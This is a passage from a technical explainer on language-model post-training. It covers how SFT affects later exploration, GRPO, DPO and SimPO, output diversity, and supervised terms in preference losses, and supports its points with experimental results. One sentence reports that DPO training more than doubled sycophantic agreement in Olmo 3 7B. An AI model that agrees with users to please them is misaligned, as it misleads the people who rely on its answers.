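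The amount of data XPO needs depends on coverability, which is coverage under the best possible sampling distribution instead of under the reference model. With four possible answers, sampling each equally often gives a value of 4, however narrow the SFT model is. Depending on coverability removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ found in the proof about online DPO. The bound assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is hard for a neural network and probably becomes harder as β shrinks.

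In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of XPO and of iterative DPO from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model. XPO finished with a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, XPO scored 27.2% and iterative DPO scored 24.9%. They caution that changing the random seed can move these scores by 3 or 4 points, so neither gap shows that the bonus helped.

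Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind some similar methods, which add a bonus equal to the best achievable value of the KL-penalised reward. They prove that under a KL penalty, this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so it adds no exploration. With some other penalties, it favours answers that the reference model already writes often. The practical version of XPO avoids this problem because its extra term acts directly on the policy's probabilities.

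They also propose a general family of bonuses and compare three of them with iterative DPO. The differences on chat were small and mixed. With a KL penalty and a Llama-3-8B SFT model, the three bonuses scored 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.7% for DPO.

The gains were larger on mathematics, in an experiment designed around rare correct answers. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000 problems. They then measured pass@16 on three test sets:

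| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| Three bonuses, range | 92.8–93.0% | 64.6–65.8% | 28.2–29.5% |

This fits the theory, in which a bonus matters most when the reference model rarely writes the best answer. The table doesn't include results for Qwen2.5-7B before training, so it can't show whether the bonuses widened the range of problems the model could solve or only prevented DPO from narrowing it.

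## Experiments on SFT and later exploration

In the four-answer example, SFT could make the best answer rarer or more common, and experiments have found both effects. Most of these experiments follow SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics or puzzles, where a program can check the answers. Their results apply only partly to DPO and SimPO.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. GRPO therefore needs a starting model whose answers vary.

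### Extra SFT epochs before reinforcement learning

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, and scored them on seven maths benchmarks. When they repeated SFT on the same examples, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct's score before reinforcement learning kept rising for four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score before reinforcement learning, but its score after reinforcement learning fell as SFT went on.

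In most of their experiments, though, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Repetition did harm only when it was heavier than this.

Scores after SFT could also be misleading when comparing choices of examples. SFT on the shortest solutions raised scores faster than SFT on a random selection, but those models scored much lower after reinforcement learning. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but probably gains less from them.

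In one setting, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning, which is a correlation of about 0.66. Two other measures were better predictors. One is the held-out loss, meaning the SFT loss on examples kept out of training. The other is pass@64. The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT models by their final scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

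| What varied between SFT models | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss predicts performance after GRPO only among models trained on the same kind of data, because otherwise it also reflects differences in style between the datasets. Pass@64 doesn't have this limit. It probably predicts well because GRPO mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones, so it can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. Kang and colleagues tested only GRPO and left DPO as an open question.

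Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined an extreme case in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained EvoLM-4B, a small research model, on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs, then ran the same GRPO stage on both versions. The overall score gives equal weight to five maths benchmarks and three tests of other subjects.

| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs | 32 epochs, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token after SFT | 0.184 | 0.024 | not given |
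| MATH-500 pass@1 before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| Overall score before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Overall score after reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 |

The extra 30 epochs barely changed pass@1 on MATH-500, but the score with several attempts per problem fell from 30.5% to 27.0%. During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the other model, but its weights moved less and its reward rose less. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity. At an entropy of 0.024, the model also writes nearly the same answer every time, so many GRPO groups would contain no differences in reward.

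Their repair, Rejuvenation, first averages the overtrained weights equally with the base model's, then finds the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident tokens and resets them to their base values. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, and the reset added 0.5.

The repaired model had by far the lowest score before reinforcement learning, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected it. But its final score is only 0.5 points higher than the two-epoch model's. The repair is mainly useful to someone who has an overtrained checkpoint and the base weights but can't repeat SFT.

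The effect was weaker in a second experiment, in which Qwen3-8B used tools to handle customer requests. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained model did worse on retail tasks (70.3% versus 78.3%) but better on airline tasks (19.9% versus 16.1%).

### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

Because Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, researchers can see which training stage makes a model's answers less diverse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a separate model to measure how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

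| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both families that used it. DPO reduced diversity only a little in Think, which had little left, but a good deal in Instruct. A developer who protects diversity during SFT can therefore still lose it during DPO.

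The data seem to matter as much as the method. Think's SFT examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. This further SFT made the answers more varied, recovering well over a third of the lost diversity.

A model can lose diversity and still solve about as many problems. On GSM8K, all the models solved 94–97% of problems within 16 attempts, although single-attempt accuracy was 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Much of the base model's variety there came from wrong answers. When only correct answers were compared, 38% of the loss in diversity remained on the coding test MBPP and 83% remained on IFEval. The IFEval loss is more worrying for later training because it removes acceptable alternatives.

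Story writing shows the trade-off most clearly. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the diversity and won about half of its comparisons.

### Varied solutions in the SFT data

If narrow SFT data make a model's answers narrow, more varied data should help later training. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested this in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, using correct solutions from a single pool. A simple program labelled the reasoning steps in each solution and recorded their order. The researchers used these records to choose two sets of equal size, one with solutions that took very different routes and one with solutions that took similar routes. SFT and GRPO were otherwise the same for both sets.

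The varied SFT set raised Olmo 3 7B's pass@8 after reinforcement learning by 16.9 points on types of puzzles that SFT had not covered. Across the whole puzzle test, the model trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other model solved. These are single runs, but a gap that wide is unlikely to come from the random seed alone.

The number of teacher models also made a large difference. After SFT on puzzles and GRPO on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.1% on MATH-500 when the SFT solutions came from one teacher and 65.1% when the same number came from twelve. Some of that gain could come from better teachers, but selecting varied solutions still raised average pass@8 on ten maths benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points when one model wrote every solution.

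Zhang and colleagues explain the gains through the chance that a GRPO group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance for a group of $G$ answers is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers per problem, raising $p$, the chance that an answer is correct, from 1% to 10% raises the chance of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect answers, from 8% to 57%. Models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how many of their groups are mixed. At 50% accuracy, no groups are mixed if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, but 99% are mixed if it solves every problem half the time.

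Their evidence for this effect is limited because they measured it on only 64 prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed groups on 54.7% of the prompts, compared with 46.9% for the other model, a difference of five prompts.

The 16.9-point gain also overstates what a developer should expect, because few people would deliberately choose similar solutions. On three public datasets, the same selection program beat random selection and several other selection rules by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%, which would be 0.6 to 5.4 points if the average score were 50.

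In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created variety by rewriting solutions. Their program, EquivAug, turns a solution into algebra or formal logic, applies rules such as $a(b+c) = ab + ac$, checks the result and has a language model write it back in words. They compared the rewritten solutions with the original solutions, paraphrases by a stronger model, and correct solutions sampled from the model itself.

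On GSM8K, paraphrasing gave the highest accuracy after SFT for all three models tested, but EquivAug gave the highest after GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.2% with paraphrasing and 67.8% with EquivAug after SFT, then 75.2% and 76.4% after GRPO. Paraphrasing seems to help the SFT score more than it helps later exploration.

EquivAug also came first in the other three settings, on a logic test, but its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.08 to 2.66 points. The smallest leads are too small to show that EquivAug is better. The paper gives two results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with what appears to be the same configuration, 76.95% and 75.06%, and that 1.89-point difference is larger than five of the six leads.

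*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani et al., 2026) supports the idea that SFT can add correct solutions as well as remove them. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, it found that SFT can increase the number of correct solution paths a model produces. Its title describes the opposite tendency in reinforcement learning, which fits the earlier finding that GRPO mainly makes existing successes more reliable. SFT is therefore sometimes the stage that makes a new solution likely enough to be sampled.

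### Gentler first stages

Better data aren't always available, so some researchers have changed the SFT loss instead. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit how far each token's probability can rise in a few steps. Their method, PSFT, compares the policy with a recent copy of itself and maximises

$$\min(r_t,\; 1+\epsilon), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

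With their usual ε of 0.28, if a token had probability 0.10 in the copy, training stops pushing its probability up once it passes 0.128. The current model then replaces the copy, and the token's probability can rise again. Ordinary SFT has no such limit. The copy has to be updated because the model learned much less from the examples when the copy was fixed.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long maths solutions, then ran a variant of GRPO:

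| | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, PSFT | Llama, SFT | Llama, PSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths average before reinforcement learning | 48.0 | 47.0 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Maths average after reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 53.3 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Average of other tests after reinforcement learning | 59.9 | 64.1 | 53.2 | 62.0 |

PSFT started about one point behind ordinary SFT in mathematics and finished about one point ahead. Its entropy stayed smooth over roughly ten epochs, whereas ordinary SFT's entropy dropped sharply after each epoch, even with an added KL penalty.

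PSFT's larger gains outside mathematics come mostly from instruction following. Ordinary SFT badly damaged that skill, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it. Llama finished with an IFEval score of 31.9% after SFT and 71.0% after PSFT. Without IFEval, PSFT's lead outside mathematics shrinks from 4.2 to 1.6 points for Qwen and from 8.8 to 3.7 points for Llama.

Preference training can also replace SFT as the first stage. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Metis-SPECS* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text. They used a short round of GRPO to train a model to write its reasoning and answer between the required tags, then used its answers as the chosen ones. The rejected answers were also correct but broke the format, for example by leaving out tags. The first stage therefore taught mainly the format and left problem-solving to the later reinforcement learning.

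After that final stage, the model averaged 50.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 47.7 when the first stage was SFT. The result doesn't show that DPO alone would do as well, because the loss included a supervised term. The starting model had also already been tuned for chat and followed the format 42% of the time, so its cold-start problem was much milder than a base model's would be.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from their 7B SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint that followed it. Starting from the DPO checkpoint gave consistently better results, and starting from the SFT checkpoint was not better on any test. On tests that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval, the DPO model often kept its existing lead. Because the DPO checkpoint had also been through SFT, these results support adding DPO between SFT and reinforcement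 learning, but they don't support dropping SFT.

### What applies to DPO and SimPO

Every preference pair used in offline DPO or SimPO already contains a chosen and a rejected answer, so the GRPO results about mixed groups don't transfer to training on a dataset such as UltraFeedback.

They matter more when a developer builds preference pairs from the SFT model's own answers. If five samples are nearly identical, the highest and lowest scores may differ mainly because of errors in the reward model, which would make the preference label close to random. An SFT model with very low entropy is therefore a poor source of on-policy pairs, whichever preference loss is used next.

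Overtrained weights might also be hard for any later method to change, but Liu, Liu and colleagues tested only GRPO. The most direct evidence for DPO comes from another experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the chosen answers from UltraFeedback with SFT or PSFT, and then ran DPO:

| First stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, before DPO | After DPO | Arena-Hard before DPO | After DPO |
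|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% |
| PSFT with twice the steps | 12.0% | 19.3% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| PSFT | 11.8% | 23.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |

The order reversed after DPO, and the model that had scored lowest now scored highest. It beat the model that had started with ordinary SFT by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.9 on Arena-Hard. Both differences are well outside the benchmarks' sampling error.

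PSFT's advantage in the table could come from its clipping or from a lighter first stage of training. Doubling the PSFT steps removed more than half of the advantage on both benchmarks, which suggests that the amount of training was responsible. Testing ordinary SFT with fewer steps or a lower learning rate would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The set-up may also make SFT look worse than usual. Both stages used UltraFeedback, so the model had already learned the chosen answers before DPO compared them with the rejected ones. Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results when they reused prompts this way.

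Still, two earlier findings agree with the result. For Zephyr, extra SFT epochs made longer DPO training harmful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a smaller SFT learning rate raised AlpacaEval 2 scores after DPO but gave mixed results with SimPO. The evidence for gentler SFT is reasonably good for DPO but unsettled for SimPO.

### How far preference training changes what SFT set

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied PPO, DPO and SimPO directly, but looked at models' opinions instead of their problem-solving. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and took five answers to each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

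SFT changed these stances quickly. Training a 3B Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

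Preference training on UltraFeedback then changed the stances less. The table shows the change in the probability of a neutral answer:

| | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which understates them. SimPO also raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than SFT on Alpaca raised it on immigration. A fairer summary is that preference training usually left the stance from SFT recognisable.

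Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in common datasets differ much more in style than in opinion. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as chosen. With supporting answers chosen, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because of its KL penalty.

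So DPO can change what SFT set if the pairs show a clear difference, but the starting point still matters. When the chosen answers were the opposing ones, DPO moved the model only part of the way, and opposition didn't become its main stance. The arithmetic from the four-answer example could explain this. If training multiplies a stance's odds by ten, a stance with a probability of 50% rises to 91%, but one at 5% rises only to 34%.

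The experiment is less useful for choosing settings. The paper says a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the reference model, but in the loss it gives, a larger β does this. It also attributes SimPO's smaller changes to the margin γ, although varying γ made little difference.

A clear difference in the trained behaviour isn't always necessary either. As described earlier, the DPO stage more than doubled sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces more of the increase to the delta learning pairs than to the GPT-judged pairs. Both sets trained the same SFT model, so what preference training changes depends heavily on how the pairs are built, and some of the changes may be unintended.

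Bhatia and colleagues measured which stances the models expressed, but didn't test whether the models could find rare good answers. Their results show that SFT's influence can last through DPO and SimPO, but not that SFT makes any answer permanently unreachable.

### Checks before the next stage

These checks work best when they compare SFT checkpoints, along with the base model where it can follow the task, using the same prompts, temperature and length limit for every model.

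1. Measure the held-out loss after each epoch. If it rises while the benchmark score also rises, the model is probably starting to memorise its examples. Try an earlier checkpoint, or add new examples instead of another epoch. Kang and colleagues suggest rejecting a checkpoint outright only if another one has both a higher score and a lower loss.

2. Measure entropy on sampled answers. A steep fall with little gain in pass@1 is the pattern that Liu, Liu and colleagues found after 32 epochs. Their values of 0.184 and 0.024 come from one small model and aren't general thresholds. The simplest remedy is an earlier checkpoint, followed by a new run with a lower learning rate or PSFT. If only the overtrained checkpoint exists, average it with the base model. In their tests, the final score hardly changed when the overtrained model's share was anywhere between 40% and 55%.

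3. Compare pass@1 with pass@k at a large k. If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, look for SFT solutions that take different routes, since paraphrases of one solution add little. If pass@k is low at every checkpoint, the model lacks the skill and needs more or better examples. With 200 problems and 64 samples each, this check takes 12,800 answers per checkpoint, so it makes sense to use the cheaper checks first to shorten the list.

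4. If the next stage samples from the SFT model, check how often the samples for one prompt differ in quality. For GRPO, count the prompts with both right and wrong answers. For on-policy DPO or SimPO, count those where the best answer is clearly better than the worst. Use several hundred prompts, because with 64 the standard error is about six points. If few prompts qualify, replace those that are too easy or too hard, or add answers from other models.

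5. For offline DPO or SimPO on an existing dataset, run a short preference stage from at least two SFT checkpoints and compare the results. Include a lightly trained checkpoint even if its score is lower, since in Zhu and colleagues' experiment the weakest model before DPO became the strongest after it.

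## Keeping a supervised term in the preference loss

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it doesn't change if both become less likely by the same factor. In the earlier example pair, the reference model's log-probabilities are −30 and −40, and the policy's are −28 and −44. A policy with −48 and −64 is about 485 million times less likely to write either answer, but at β = 0.1 its DPO loss is the same:

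| Policy's log-probabilities | DPO loss | SFT loss | DPO loss + 0.01 × SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −28 and −44 | 0.44 | 28 | 0.72 |
| −48 and −64 | 0.44 | 48 | 0.92 |

SimPO has the same weakness with averages. If both answers lose 1 per token, its loss stays at 1.78.

The usual remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

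This supervised term adds almost no computation, because the preference loss already uses the chosen answer's log-probability. Whether it improves the model depends on the task and the quality of the chosen answers.

### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the preference loss also falls. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

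They produced it in a very small experiment. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After an epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes", the opposite answer, gained much of what it lost. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the change was harmless because variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained most.

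This happens because a model's raw score for each token depends on how well the token's vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction can raise a third token's score more than the chosen token's.

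A toy version uses one number for each vector: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the state by −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards "Yes":

| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.050 |
| After a push of 1 | 0.460 | 0.529 | 0.011 |
| After a push of 2 | 0.864 | 0.135 | 0.001 |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 17 to 126, just as the loss asks, while the model switches to the opposite answer.

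For longer answers, the same effect shows up in the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. To a first approximation, a small gradient step on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\beta w\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l) + \lambda \|g_w\|^2$$

where $w$ is the DPO weight from earlier. Without the supervised term, the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's to be larger, for example because that answer is longer.

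To prevent the fall, λ must exceed $\beta w (c - 1)$, where $c = g_w \cdot g_l / \|g_w\|^2$. With β = 0.1, $w$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 1.5, the threshold is 0.025. Once the model separates the pair well and $w$ has fallen to 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.0025, so a fixed λ that was just large enough at the start is now ten times larger than necessary.

### Why some decline is normal after SFT

A falling log-probability isn't always a sign of trouble. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that some decline follows from starting at an SFT model. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward is

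$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

KL divergence can't be negative, so this average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, and training raises the better one to 80% and lowers the other to 20%. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22, even though the better answer has become more likely.

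If the SFT model was trained on the chosen answers from the preference data and has learned their distribution, those answers are like samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability must fall during DPO. In a test on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected summaries fell during DPO when it followed such an SFT stage. Without that stage, the chosen summaries' rewards stayed above zero.

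Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had not been through SFT, so SFT isn't the only cause. They found it with IPO in place of DPO as well. They add that DPO has often improved general chat models, so displacement in that setting may often be benign. A moderate decline in the probability of the preferred answers is expected after SFT on those same answers, and reading what the model now writes instead is a more useful check.

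### CPO, ORPO and other combined losses

CPO combines the supervised term with a version of DPO that has no reference model. ORPO also has no reference model, and it compares the odds of the two answers. To compute the odds, it converts the average log-probability per token to a typical token probability $p$ and takes $p/(1-p)$. For the example pair, $p$ is 0.247 for the chosen answer and 0.333 for the rejected one, which gives odds of 0.33 and 0.50. The preference part of the loss is $-\log \sigma$ of the difference in log-odds.

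The table gives both parts of each loss for the example pair, before multiplying by λ. The formulas follow Meng and colleagues, with β = 0.1 for the first two rows and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO.

| Loss | Preference part | Supervised part | λ multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a supervised term | 0.44 | 28 (sum over tokens) | the supervised part |
| CPO | 0.18 | 28 (sum over tokens) | the supervised part |
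| SimPO with a supervised term | 1.78 | 28 (sum over tokens) | the supervised part |
| ORPO | 0.93 | 1.4 (average per token) | the preference part |

λ has the opposite effect in ORPO, where raising it makes the supervised term less important. At λ = 0.1, that term accounts for 1.4 of the total loss of 1.49. Because most of its loss is SFT, ORPO can train a base model in one stage. The earlier comparison of one-stage and two-stage recipes showed that the same term limited ORPO's performance when the model had already been through a separate SFT stage.

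### Why λ depends on summing or averaging

A sum over tokens and an average differ by a factor of the answer's length. The effect is easiest to see in the upward weight that each part of the loss puts on a chosen token:

| | 20-token answer | 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at the start, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Summed supervised term, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Averaged supervised term, λ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |

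With a 300-token answer and λ = 0.1, the summed term has twice DPO's weight, while the averaged term has less than 1% of it. The 0.025 threshold in the gradient example was for a summed term. If averaged over 300 tokens, the term would need λ = 7.5 to give the same protection.

A paper's formula may not show whether its code sums or averages the supervised loss over tokens. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* prints a sum but reports that at λ = 0.5, the supervised and DPO parts of the loss were about equal at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so the supervised loss must have been about 1.4 before weighting by λ. The code probably averages, because 1.4 is a plausible average per token, while the sum for an answer of several hundred tokens would normally be in the hundreds.

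Two losses of the same size can influence training differently. At β = 0.01, DPO starts with a weight of 0.005 on each chosen token. For a 300-token answer, a supervised term of equal size, averaged over tokens with λ = 0.5, adds about 0.0017 per token, or a third as much.

### The argument for the term as a regulariser

The supervised term can look like an improvised fix, but Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give it a theoretical basis in *Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*. The starting point is that preference pairs leave the quality of many answers uncertain. Many reward functions fit the pairs about equally well, and some of them badly overrate answers outside the data. A cautious learner would choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward function that still fits:

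$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \eta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ measures how badly a reward function fits the pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, and η weights this loss. The objective includes the baseline policy $\pi_0$ because only differences in reward matter. The inner minimum is the adversary in the title, since it selects a reward that fits the data but scores the policy poorly relative to the baseline.

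The next step is to swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a given reward. For a fixed $r$, the DPO derivation already gives the best policy $\pi_r$, and the best value of the KL-penalised reward is $\beta \log Z$. The same derivation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] + \beta \log Z$$

Subtracting this from the best value cancels $\beta \log Z$. The fit $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$ becomes the DPO loss of $\pi_r$, and the reference term is a constant, which leaves

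$$\min_\pi \; \eta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Dividing by η gives DPO plus a supervised term with λ = β/η. If the baseline's answers are the chosen answers, this is the usual combined loss. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, so the supervised term is a sum over tokens. When the preference data are plentiful and reliable, the fit to them should count for more, which suggests a smaller λ.

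The argument assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent every optimal policy, and that training finds the minimum. It also swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is safe if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that a mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. The rewards that a neural network can represent may not form such a set. The guarantee applies only to policies that the data and the baseline cover well, so the term does not help find good answers that are missing from both.

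In the earlier three-answer example, DPO alone could reach zero loss with most of the probability on an unlabelled answer. With any positive λ, the lowest combined loss puts all the probability on the chosen answer, as SFT would. The size of λ here affects only how strongly training pulls towards that optimum before it stops. The supervised term therefore protects against a bad unlabelled answer, but it also discourages one that is better than the chosen answer.

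### Effects on chat scores and mathematics

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO with the supervised term on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. They trained the other methods on the same pairs. "AlpacaEval 2" refers to the length-controlled win rate on that benchmark.

| Method | Supervised term | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 26.0% | 68.7% |
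| SimPO | no | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| SimPO with the term | yes | 41.4% | 64.1% |
| DPO | no | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| IPO | no | 46.8% | 56.3% |
| KTO | no | 34.1% | 66.4% |
| ORPO | yes | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| CPO | yes | 34.1% | 67.8% |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.9% | 68.2% |
| RRHF | yes | 37.9% | 58.7% |

SLiC-HF and RRHF are older losses that penalise a pair only when the chosen answer's score isn't far enough above the rejected answer's. Adding a supervised term to SimPO recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on GSM8K but removed 12.3 of the 27.7 points gained on AlpacaEval 2. Scores on the other knowledge and reasoning tests changed less. TruthfulQA fell from 63.9% to 60.5%, and MMLU barely changed.

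Meng and colleagues conclude that models trained with a supervised term in the objective keep their performance in mathematics. The table mostly supports this, but RRHF lost ten points with the term, and KTO lost only 2.3 without it. In the Mistral-Base setting, RRHF lost even more, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 28.1% to 4.8%. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 36.9% with ORPO, which has a supervised term, but only to 40.3% with DPO, which doesn't.

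In the table, the methods that declined least in mathematics also gained least in chat. The chosen answers here were the starting model's own best samples, so making them more likely probably kept the model close to where it started. If so, the supervised term preserved mathematics by limiting change overall, and a lower learning rate might do the same.

The earlier learning-rate test suggests that lowering the learning rate can work better than adding a supervised term. Halving SimPO's learning rate recovered more than 90% of the drop in GSM8K score and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 9.1 points. The two tests scored GSM8K differently, so only the shares of the drop recovered are comparable. The test of the supervised term also gives a single result, and a smaller λ might have kept more of the chat gain.

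The supervised term should help with mathematics in particular, because changing one token can make a correct answer wrong, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". With such pairs, displacement can make the correct working less likely along with the error. Pal and colleagues, whose work Meng and colleagues cite, largely solved this problem by adding a supervised loss calibrated against the reference model. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang and colleagues, 2024), which applies preference training to reasoning in repeated rounds, also includes a supervised term.

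For DPO on general chat, the gain from a small supervised term appears to be small. Yuan and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 on Llama-3-8B, starting from the same SFT model each time. The best was 0.03:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Chosen answer more likely than rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with the term, λ = 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |

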